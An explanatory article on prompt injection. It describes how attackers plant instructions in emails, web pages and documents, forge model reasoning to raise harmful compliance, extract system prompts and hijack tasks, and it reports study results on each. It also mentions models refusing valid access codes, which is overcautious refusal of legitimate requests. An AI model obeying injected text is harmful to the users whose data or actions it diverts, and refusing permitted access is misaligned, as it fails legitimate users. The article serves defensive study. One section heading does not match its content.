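# How the prompt, context window, retrieval system and tools of a generative model can each be used to manipulate it

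## How an application assembles the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such a model. The model can't access email or the web by itself, and it doesn't retain earlier conversations. Ordinary software around it collects text from sources such as emails, web pages and past conversations, then combines it into a prompt. The prompt is everything the model receives for one response, including parts the user never sees. Anyone who can add text to the prompt may be able to influence the response.

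An office assistant might be able to read an employee's mailbox and the company's shared documents, search the web and send mail. For *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) built a very similar application to use as a test target. It was a chat application that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had tools for searching the web, opening pages, reading and sending email, looking up an address book and keeping notes. They designed it as a guess at future products, but by the time they published, they described it as a close mock-up of real ones.

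### One request from start to finish

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check whether the caterer has confirmed Thursday's lunch, look up its cancellation terms, and email it the headcount from the event plan.

Part of the prompt exists before the employee types anything. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, such as whom the assistant serves, what tone it takes and what it must leave alone. The prompt also describes the assistant's three tools, which search mail, search the web and send mail. Each description gives the tool's name and the inputs it needs, and explains in ordinary prose what the tool does and when to use it. Developers who build on Claude send these tool definitions to its maker, Anthropic, in a separate field. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software then merges the definitions, the tool settings and the developer's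 instructions into a single system prompt. Anthropic also tells developers that a detailed description is by far the most important factor in how well a tool performs, so whoever writes the description has real influence over what the model does.

The employee's request comes next. The headcount is in the event plan, so the application searches the shared documents for passages that seem to match the request and copies a few of them into the prompt before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It lets a model use facts that were not in its training data, or that changed this morning, without retraining. Applications differ in how they rank passages, but they all insert the selected passages as text, in the words of whoever wrote them.

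The model's first output is a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here, the call is a mail search for the caterer. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes, the model only returns the call, and either the developer's application or Anthropic runs it. The software then adds the caterer's email to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the whole prompt. The second run produces a web search for the cancellation terms, the third a call that sends the headcount, and the fourth a short report to the employee. An agent is a model that works in such a loop, calling tools and reading the results before it decides what to do next.

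By the fourth run, the prompt contains text written by the developer, the employee, the colleagues who edited the event plan, the caterer, a website owner and the model itself.

### One sequence of tokens

OpenAI (2025) gave an unusually complete picture of the joined text when it released its gpt-oss models, which other people can run on their own machines. Its guide to the "harmony" format, the layout on which it trained them, works through a question about the weather in San Francisco. The final input is one continuous string. It opens with general settings such as the date, then gives the developer's instructions and the tool definitions, then the question, the model's reasoning, its call to a weather tool and the tool's reply. It breaks off where the model's next message should begin. (OpenAI calls the developer's part of this string the developer message and keeps "system message" for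 the settings. Most people would call the developer's part the system prompt.)

Markers divide the string into messages. One marker opens a message and is followed by a role tag, which labels the source: system, developer, user, assistant or the name of a tool. Another marker shows where the content starts, and a further one closes the message. Software then converts the whole string, including the markers, into tokens. These are the units of text, often pieces of words, that a model reads and writes, and each has a number. In the harmony format, the marker that opens a message is number 200006, and it appears in the same sequence as the tokens for the question about San Francisco. The model predicts the next token from that sequence, appends it and predicts again. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues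 that a model does not distinguish instructions from data at all, because there is "only ever 'next token'".

Role tags are an attempt to restore the distinction. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless one of these sources grants it. Under this ranking, the assistant can use information from the caterer's email but should not obey instructions in it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still put the ranking at the core of the document, and most of the changes listed for August 2026 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern other matters.

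However, the ranking describes what OpenAI is training for, and the company concedes in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully match the document. Models learn to respect role tags only imperfectly. The labels are also coarse. The application sets the role of each message, and OpenAI describes the user role as covering both input from end users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A passage from the event plan may therefore arrive under the same label as the employee's own request, unless the developer marks it as untrusted.

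All of this has to fit into the context window, which is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. The window has a fixed maximum size for each model, measured in tokens. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the limit, OpenAI's software cuts the history and gives priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know that this has happened, or which parts the model can still read.

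For the office assistant, the parts of the prompt and the people behind them are as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Who writes it | Who else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's settings and rules | The company that supplies the model | Nobody outside that company |
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | Anyone with access to the developer's code |
| Tool descriptions | The developer, or an outside firm that supplies the tool | That firm, when it updates the tool |
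| User's message | The employee | The author of any text the employee pastes in |
| Passages from shared documents | Colleagues | Anyone with editing rights, and outsiders whose files a colleague saves there |
| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Anyone whose words the sender quotes or forwards |
| Web pages | The site's owner | Anyone who can post on the site |
| Model's earlier output | The model | Anyone whose text shaped that output |

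OpenAI notes that users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes the model's exchanges with tools, but may be unaware of any developer or system messages. Outsiders can also add text to what the model reads. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who put text on a page that a search will find, send it in an email, or get the user to copy a doctored snippet from a website and paste it into the chat.

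### Injection, jailbreaks and what attackers want

Prompt injection is text from a less trusted source that a model obeys as if it came from a more trusted one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. An employee might word a message so that the office assistant drops its developer's rules and recites its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that the model later reads, as the caterer could do with a line in its email. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies.

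A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as directions for making a weapon. It works against the model's training, and can do so in a bare chat window with no mailbox or documents attached. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularized the term "prompt injection", has objected to people using it for jailbreaks too, and titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024). Under his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

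The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are still used inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaks as a form of prompt injection. A single text can also contain both. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but Greshake and colleagues found that it followed one that reached it indirectly.

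As for motives, Greshake and colleagues sort them under six headings borrowed from computer security. For the office assistant four plainer ones will do.

An attacker may plant text to make a model give false answers or to obtain private data. In tests, planted text led Bing Chat to summarize search results wrongly and to slant its political answers to suit a persona that the text described. In a test of data theft, Bing Chat made small talk with a test user posing as a journalist, steered the conversation to his real name, and then pressed him to follow a link. The planted text had only instructed it to be persuasive without raising suspicion, and the model came up with the conversation itself.

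An attacker can make an assistant take unwanted actions only if it has tools. When the mock assistant read a planted email, it looked up the user's contacts and sent them the same text, which could then take control of any other assistant that read their mail. The least dramatic aim is to disrupt the service. Planted text can make an assistant useless, slow it down, or garble its search queries, which the user may not notice.

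Greshake and colleagues showed that each outcome could happen on the systems of 2023, but they did not measure how often. Some of their attacks were also fragile. Text planted in a software package to sway a coding assistant was much less effective when it was part of a larger program.

### Where the term came from

The first known report was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company wrote to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness in GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, and published the correspondence on 22 September. Ten days after that email, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wondered in a tweet whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison has since credited that user with coining the term, four months before he used it himself.

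The problem drew wider attention in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate English text into French. The text contained an instruction, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating the text. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but the result was the same. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security hole and named it prompt injection. Developers were building products by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed, which reminded him of SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text from a form becomes part of a command to the database.

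On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support working from home.

In all these cases the attacker was the person typing, and the harm, mostly embarrassment, fell on the developer. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues asked what happens when someone other than the user supplies the instructions. They called this "indirect prompt injection". The victim here is the user, who asks an ordinary question and gets an answer determined by a third party's text.

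Models have become much harder to fool since then, though not uniformly. Willison's weblog archive, *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a public challenge that ended in June 2026. Some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. The July entries describe an attack in which Microsoft's Copilot could copy hidden text from Word documents into new ones, and the text could then spread from those.

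### The claim to test

The history and the table both suggest that each feature added to a model also adds people who can influence it. With a bare chatbot, those people are its maker, its developer and its user. Connecting a mailbox adds everyone who knows the address, connecting shared documents adds everyone who can edit them, and adding web search adds anyone who can publish a page.

Chu (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives an adversary more to exploit. The survey sorts 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern. This is good evidence that attacks exist on many parts, but it cannot show that every added feature allows a new attack. Chu states the claim as a premise in the introduction.

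The office assistant gives some reason to doubt the word "each" in the claim that each of these components can be used to manipulate a model. The tool that sends mail lets hardly anyone new put text in the prompt, apart from whoever wrote its description. It mainly increases the harm a stranger's text can do, because text that could previously spoil an answer can now cause an email to be sent. A longer list of writers also doesn't mean that more of them succeed. Everyone who emailed the assistant in the June challenge could put text in front of the model, and none of them got the secret. The claim therefore needs separate evidence about who can get text to the model and how often that text manipulates it.

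## Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

SQL injection, the older attack to which Willison compared prompt injection, has a reliable fix. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose the caterer's website lets customers look up their orders by typing a name. The programmer can write the lookup in two ways:

```
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")
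run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", name)
```

The upper line puts whatever the customer typed between two quotation marks and sends the database a single string. The database treats the next quotation mark as the end of the name, so a customer who types one ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of what they typed as part of the command. If they add a condition that is always true, they get every customer's orders.

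The lower line is a parameterised query. It sends the command with a question mark in place of the name, and sends the name separately. The database determines the structure of the command without using the name, so nothing in the name can alter it. If a customer types SQL, the database searches for that text as a name.

The fix works only where programmers use it, and SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Where programmers do use it, the database doesn't treat the customer's text as a command, however it is worded.

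### The argument that a model has no boundary to enforce

In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that developers who expect a similar fix for prompt injection will protect themselves badly. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can make it keep them apart. He also cites some ARM processors, which tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the tags. A language model only predicts the next token, and it has no separate slot for the caterer's email equivalent to the question mark in the query.

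On this view, detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions over data and marking untrusted text are all ways of imposing a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant whose powers an outsider can misuse, and limit the damage it can do.

His confidence in this varies within the post. He writes that it is "very possible" that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and later that there is a good chance of this, but in between he says without qualification that the risk can't be mitigated. He makes a good case that models lack the boundary, but says much less about why nobody could build one. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a Pillar Security researcher who contributes to OWASP, called the problem unsolved for much the same reason, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt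 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

Another difference is that the office assistant has to understand the caterer's email, whereas a database never has to understand the customer's name. The email may contain requests that matter, such as a deadline for the headcount, and the employee may even want the assistant to do what it asks. If nothing in its data could influence the model, it would be safe but unable to do this work.

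### Training models to rank their sources

OpenAI addresses this by training models to follow its ranking of roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. The original ranking placed the model's earlier output below the user's message and above tool results.

Lower-ranked text can still contain instructions that the model should follow. A developer's car-sales assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks it to, because the request fits the developer's purpose. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to proceed.

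Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked text. To produce examples for web browsing, they trained another model to plant distracting instructions in search results, and rewarded it when the planted text worked. They simplified the web browsing examples by treating every instruction on a web page as one to ignore.

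Wallace and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. Robustness rose by up to 63% compared with a version trained the same way but without these examples. It rose by up to 34% on attacks deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Stating the ranking in the system message without this training worked much less well. The trained model was also more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

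OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the policy as a rule about sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions of the i-th role allow, counting from the top. Then, for each role in turn:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one response, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

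Suppose the developer forbids the office assistant to send documents outside the company, and the caterer's email tells it to forward the event plan. The assistant can't follow both instructions, so under the rule it ignores the email's. But if nobody higher up has forbidden forwarding, the email's instruction conflicts with nothing, and under the rule alone the model would obey it. OpenAI's Model Spec prevents this by giving tool results no authority of their own. The model then has to tell where an instruction came from even when it contradicts nothing.

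Guo and colleagues used the ranking to train GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses as it practises. The tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret, were easy apart from the conflict. An attacking model wrote the conflicting message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. A short program graded GPT-5-Mini's response. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid testers who could keep refining their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one.

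The improvement carried over to kinds of attack not included in the training. But the training only made attacks harder to find and did not eliminate them. When Guo and colleagues froze the retrained model and trained a new attacker against it, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

Newer work refines the training data. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), for instance, pairs two text-processing instructions and runs code to produce the answer to each, so that the model can learn to prefer one instruction over the other. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also teach models to favor the system prompt, because most recorded conversations show a model obeying it. If so, role tags do affect how much influence text has on a model, and software that puts a stranger's text under the wrong tag gives that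 text extra influence.

### A measure of separation

A model can fail to separate instructions from data even when nobody is attacking it, so none of these tests isolates the underlying weakness. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) describe a simulated email client in which they told a model from Microsoft's Phi-3 family to summarize some emails and never act on requests in them. One email asked its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model issued a call to send the confirmation.

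To measure the weakness, they treat a model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and an unrelated instruction x, which they call a probe. The separation score compares what happens when the probe is in one input or the other:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two distributions of responses differ, the plus sign joins two texts, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joins its two inputs into one text and ignores where the join was would score zero, because the probe has the same effect in either input. A model that carries out instructions only from the instruction input would score high.

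Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so the practical score is an approximation based on probe questions with one-word answers. In one example, the task is to judge whether a piece of business news is positive or negative, and the probe is a question about what people call a group of crows. If the word "murder" appears in the response, the model has answered the probe instead of judging the tone of the news. The score considers only cases in which the model gives the telltale word when the probe is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the model does not give the word when the probe is in the data.

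On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Size did not help, and GPT-4 (20.8%) did worse than GPT-3.5 (56.6%). Zverev and colleagues suspect this is because larger models are better at doing two tasks at once.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they were. No model had a true data input, so the experiment put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, and developers train models to do what users ask. When the prompt spelled out which part was data, GPT-4's score went up to 95.3%, although it still answered hundreds of probes it should have left alone. (GPT-4 had also helped to write the test items, which may have favoured it.)

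Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) raised the average of the seven other models from 37.5% to 95.5%. When the models were supposed to answer the probes, their ability to do so fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. Zverev and colleagues thought a real solution would probably need a change of architecture, but pointed out that experiments like theirs can never prove that existing techniques cannot provide one.

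### Role confusion

A model may get a low separation score because it fails to register where a piece of text came from, or because it registers the source and acts on the text anyway. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked inside several models to find out which explanation is right. They conclude that models infer who is speaking mainly from how the text is written, and that text from an outside source can gain the authority of a role by imitating it, which they call role confusion.

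They use a role probe, which is unrelated to the probe questions in the separation test. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A role probe is a simple classifier that uses those numbers to estimate which role the token belongs to. Training one on ordinary conversations would not work, because text with a user tag also sounds like a user, and the classifier could learn to detect either the tag or the style.

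So they took passages of neutral web text and wrapped each one in five different tags in turn, for system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (Many recent models write out their reasoning under its own tag before they answer.) The wording was identical under every tag, so the probe could learn only the tag's effect. They trained the probe on about 1,250 sequences per model, excluding the tags' own tokens. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. "Userness" is the probability that the token belongs to the user, and "CoTness", after "chain of thought", is the probability that it belongs to the model's reasoning.

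The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's text and the final answers stayed at 5% or below. The probe therefore worked on real dialogue, which it had never seen. Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags. The reasoning still had a CoTness of 83%, so the probe had not merely learned to detect tags. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The reasoning had 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, which shows that the style of the text affected the measurements more than its tags did.

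One chat about tomatoes is weak evidence, so they repeated the experiment on four models, using text from 200 conversations. This time they put users' messages inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the correct role, tool, stayed below 20%.

Ye and colleagues go further and say that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation. But their measurements show that the tags do have some effect, although it is far too small to serve as a security boundary. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for instance, the tool tag lowered Userness from 83.6% to 75.7% and raised the tool reading from 4.1% to 19.5%.

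Position mattered more than style for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe classified text near the start of the prompt as system text whether or not it had the system tag, while a correctly tagged system prompt placed later scored only about 5%.

### From internal readings to successful attacks

These readings matter only if they affect what the model does. To test this, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to a request that the model would normally refuse. The added text imitated the model's reasoning style and concluded that the request was acceptable. If the model identified this text as the user's, the model should have dismissed it.

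Six OpenAI models complied with 0–4% of 313 harmful requests, whether asked directly or under standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three GPT-5 models with 17–52%. In a separate test, an agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send away a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in 0–2% of runs, except with gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded in 56–70%.

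When another model rewrote the forged passages in ordinary prose while keeping the argument the same, attack success fell from 61% to 10%. It dropped sharply in every model tested.

Forgeries that gave absurd reasons, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as those that gave plausible ones (60% against 63%), so the quality of the argument seems to have hardly mattered. It is therefore unlikely that confusion about roles played no part and the success rate fell so far only because rewriting made the passages slightly less persuasive.

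The probe readings moved in the same direction. In gpt-oss-20b, CoTness averaged 79% for forged passages, 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten passages. Across 626 attempts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest.

The last experiment used no forged reasoning and most closely resembles the attacks that agents face in practice. Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b summarize Wikipedia pages that contained a hidden command to send away a file of credentials. They kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 versions, some of which explicitly said that the command came from a particular role. The versions that attributed it to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% for Userness, so merely claiming that the command came from the user was enough to raise its Userness.

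Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% for commands with the lowest Userness to 70% for those with the highest. The relationship held after adjusting for the role the surrounding text claimed.

This is strong evidence that Userness predicts success, and somewhat weaker evidence that it causes success. The command never changed, and the researchers measured Userness before the model responded, so the response cannot have influenced the measurement. But the same surroundings that raise Userness could make a model more compliant in some other way, and the adjustment accounts only for the claimed role. The rewriting experiment is better evidence of causation because the researchers deliberately changed the style.

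Models also use cues other than style to identify roles. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes cues in a message's content from cues in the structure around it, such as text that looks like the start of a new message. Models generally treat imitation content as genuine when it comes with imitation structure. A model that tracked roles correctly would rely only on the special tokens that actually open a message.

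### Perceiving a role or recognizing an attack

Suppose an agent reads a web page that tells it to upload a file of passwords, and does not comply. Ye and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons, which they call role perception and memorization. With role perception, the model registers the text as tool output, which has no authority, so the wording of the command doesn't matter. With memorization, the model recognizes the request as an attack because it met many requests for password files in training, so an unfamiliar kind of request can still succeed.

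A standard benchmark cannot tell these apart, because the model passes either way. Ye and colleagues think that current defences rest mostly on memorization. Besides their probe readings, they cite studies in which models with near-perfect benchmark scores gave way almost every time to people who adapted their attacks. (How often attacks succeed against current systems is a separate question, which needs data from many more models.)

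Memorization also has drawbacks, even when it works. A model that has learned to avoid uploads in general will be less likely to perform one when its own user asks. If developers train it to disregard text that resembles reasoning, it may become less likely to act on its own reasoning.

The researchers probed only four models, all with downloadable weights: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The experiment with 1,000 attempts used only gpt-oss-20b. They attacked o4-mini, the GPT-5 family, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and Minimax-M2 with forged reasoning but did not probe them, so the claim that role confusion explains those failures is an inference from behaviour. They neither probed nor attacked any Claude or Gemini model. They expect further safety training to teach models to spot forged reasoning, so the success rates will go out of date sooner than the explanation.

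### Whether the weakness is permanent

Models have no inherent boundary between instructions and data, but this does not prove that the problem can never be fixed. Two theoretical results seem to support that conclusion, though both depend on conditions that a designer could change.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models where instructions and data share one internal representation with no enforced separation. The proof has three parts. First, a model cannot reliably recover the origin of text from a representation that all sources share. Second, untrusted text enters the same computation that controls the model's behaviour. Third, a finite amount of training cannot guarantee the right response to every possible rephrasing of an attack, because there are endlessly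 many. Today's models usually have this shared design, but the paper recommends building models that do not. It compares prompt injection to buffer overflows, a weakness in how programs use memory that engineers contained over decades, eventually with safer programming languages.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a limit on wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also leave unchanged any prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to that one. Under further assumptions, some unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after rewriting. The theorem does not cover changes to the model itself.

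*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data to help a model distinguish it from instructions. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a word normally gets the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email. ASIDE keeps the usual embedding for instructions but rotates the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount. The tested version groups the numbers into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the marking through the wording of an email.

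They fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, on ordinary instruction-following examples that contained no attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for standard models that marked the data with special tokens and an explanation in the prompt, and usefulness changed little for most of the models. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45% to 36% on another. So the lack of a boundary is a feature of common designs that engineers can change. The change still let many attacks through, and it requires software that can identify in advance which text is data. That is easy for incoming mail but harder when an employee pastes a stranger's paragraph into a request.

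Training might also produce real role perception in models of the usual design. The prompt contains the information they need, as long as the software labels each message correctly and stops outsiders from writing genuine markers. Present models use this information poorly, but that may be due more to their training than to limits on what they could learn. Guo and colleagues' gains on unfamiliar attacks could mean that the model had begun to use the labels or that it had memorized broader patterns of attack. The experiment measured only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Role probes could help show whether training had changed how the model represents a tool result or had only taught it to refuse more requests. Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*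 (2026), for example, trains a ranking with five levels and also marks each level in the embeddings.

The evidence shows that models of the usual design cannot guarantee the separation of instructions from data that a parameterised query provides. It does not show that attacks must keep succeeding at any particular rate, or that no future design could enforce the separation. Developers can also enforce a boundary outside the model by restricting what it may do after it reads untrusted text.

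A model that identified every role correctly could still pass on false information. If the caterer's email misstates the cancellation terms, an assistant that treats the email purely as data will report the wrong terms to the employee, because its task is to report the email's contents.

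## The prompt as an interface open to anyone who can write to it

The model is supposed to treat the caterer's email as data, so obeying it is an error. But it is supposed to obey the employee's message. The employee operates the assistant by typing into a box, and anyone else who can enter text in the same box can operate the assistant too.

The employee might once have booked a meeting room through a form. If the form offers 12 rooms and 20 half-hour slots, it accepts 240 different requests, and a programmer could test every one before release. The assistant, however, accepts any text. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible messages that are only 20 tokens long. Most of them are gibberish, but a model responds to gibberish too.

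The number of possible inputs is only part of the difference between a prompt and other software interfaces. A booking form may have a comment box that accepts any text, but the software only stores the comment. SQL also allows endlessly many commands, but a fixed grammar determines what each one does, so the database can work out which tables a command touches and check the user's permissions before running it. No such grammar determines what a model will do with an English sentence, so a developer who wants to block a request has to block every way of phrasing it, including ways that nobody has thought of yet.

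### Redirecting the task and extracting the instructions

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (November 2022) named two attacks that a hostile user might make on an application built on a language model. Goal hijacking makes the model drop the developer's task and print text the attacker chose, while prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions.

Perez and Ribeiro took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page, inserted short handwritten attacks as user input, and ran the result on GPT-3. The most effective attack made the model print the attacker's text instead of doing its task 58.6% of the time when that text was a hateful sentence, and 70% of the time when it was harmless. Extracting the application's instructions was harder and depended heavily on phrasing: three ways of asking succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time. A developer who had tested only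 the weakest would have thought the application fairly safe.

Of the five versions of GPT-3 tested, the most capable was also the easiest to redirect, perhaps because it was better at following instructions in general. That pattern did not hold a year later, when OpenAI's GPT-4 resisted attacks better than weaker models of the time. OpenAI has since retired all five GPT-3 versions.

### A game of attack and defence

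The evidence on GPT-4 comes from *Tensor Trust* by Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), who built an online game around the same two aims. Each player had a bank account guarded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The player chose an access code and wrote instructions to go before and after whatever a visitor typed. The model had to reply "access granted" to anyone who entered the code and to nobody else. Attackers could see neither the code nor the instructions. If they got the model to grant access anyway, they stole part of the balance, and if they failed, the defender earned a little money.

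The game accepted a defence only if the correct code opened the account, so players could not win by telling the model to refuse everyone. Real applications also have to block attackers without refusing legitimate users.

Players submitted 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Many defenders had written the access code into their instructions, so attackers extracted the instructions and then entered the code. Other attackers got the model to grant access without any code. Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks with a rough automatic method and found 16 strategies. Some attacks asked for poems or computer code, some consisted of binary digits, and some opened with long runs of a repeated character. Players also learned tricks from attacks that had beaten their own accounts and combined them, so an effective trick spread within weeks.

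The defenders mostly wrote plain instructions, often with a warning not to follow anything in the visitor's text. The game put the opening instructions in the system role and the attack in the user role, but attacks still succeeded. Toyer and colleagues found that other arrangements made little difference.

They then tested eight models on 775 attempts to gain access without the code and 569 attempts to extract it. GPT-4 did best on both while still admitting people with the right code. Some other models resisted attacks partly by refusing legitimate requests. Claude 2, for example, often rejected the correct code as if it were an attack. A small Llama model also rejected a correct code, on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access because of their answer to a question.

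Toyer and colleagues kept only attacks that had already fooled at least two of three reference models, so the scores do not measure how often an ordinary attack worked, even in 2023. The game is better evidence of how many different attacks people can find when they have a reason to look. Real applications of the time took less ingenuity to attack, and the researchers could usually override the system prompt with little effort.

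### Why a system prompt makes a poor lock

Each defence in the game was a prompt used to control access. Developers use a system prompt the same way when they write a password into it, or a rule that only managers may see the salary file. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, advises against both in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It tells developers to keep passwords and other credentials out of the system prompt, and not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control.

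Secrets are best left out of a system prompt because attackers can extract it. *Just Ask* (2026) reports recovering system prompts from all 41 models it covers, including OpenAI's o1. Its results table scores the recovered prompts by how closely repeated attempts agreed. This is weaker evidence than a match with the original, since a model might invent a similar plausible prompt twice. Agents can be harder targets because some return actions on a screen instead of prose. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction from such agents had mixed success, but that a recovered prompt made a later attack on the same agent much more effective, and that attackers could piece together partial extractions.

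If the prompt contains no secrets, a leak may embarrass the developer or help a competitor, but it gives no one access to protected data. Access control would still be a problem even if no prompt ever leaked. Suppose the office assistant's system prompt limits salary information to the personnel department, and an employee types that she works there. The model cannot verify this. The company's software records which account she logged in with and can keep the salary file out of her searches. The file then never enters the prompt, so no wording can extract it.

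A lock should also respond the same way to the same code every time. In Tensor Trust, the model's output varied slightly between runs, so players with the right code sometimes had to enter it more than once.

The public challenge of June 2026, however, is evidence that written rules can hold up against many attackers when the model is recent. The assistant's prompt included a short list of rules, one of which told it never to reveal credentials on the basis of an email, and nobody extracted its secret. Willison (2026) sees the result as a sign that the developers' training is working, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. Thousands of failed attacks do not rule out a better one. Rules in a prompt can make an attack less likely to succeed, but something other than the prompt has to control who is allowed to do what.

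### The Meta support assistant

In December 2023, a user got the chatbot on a California Chevrolet dealer's website to agree to sell him a car for a dollar. The chatbot could only write text, so he did not get the car.

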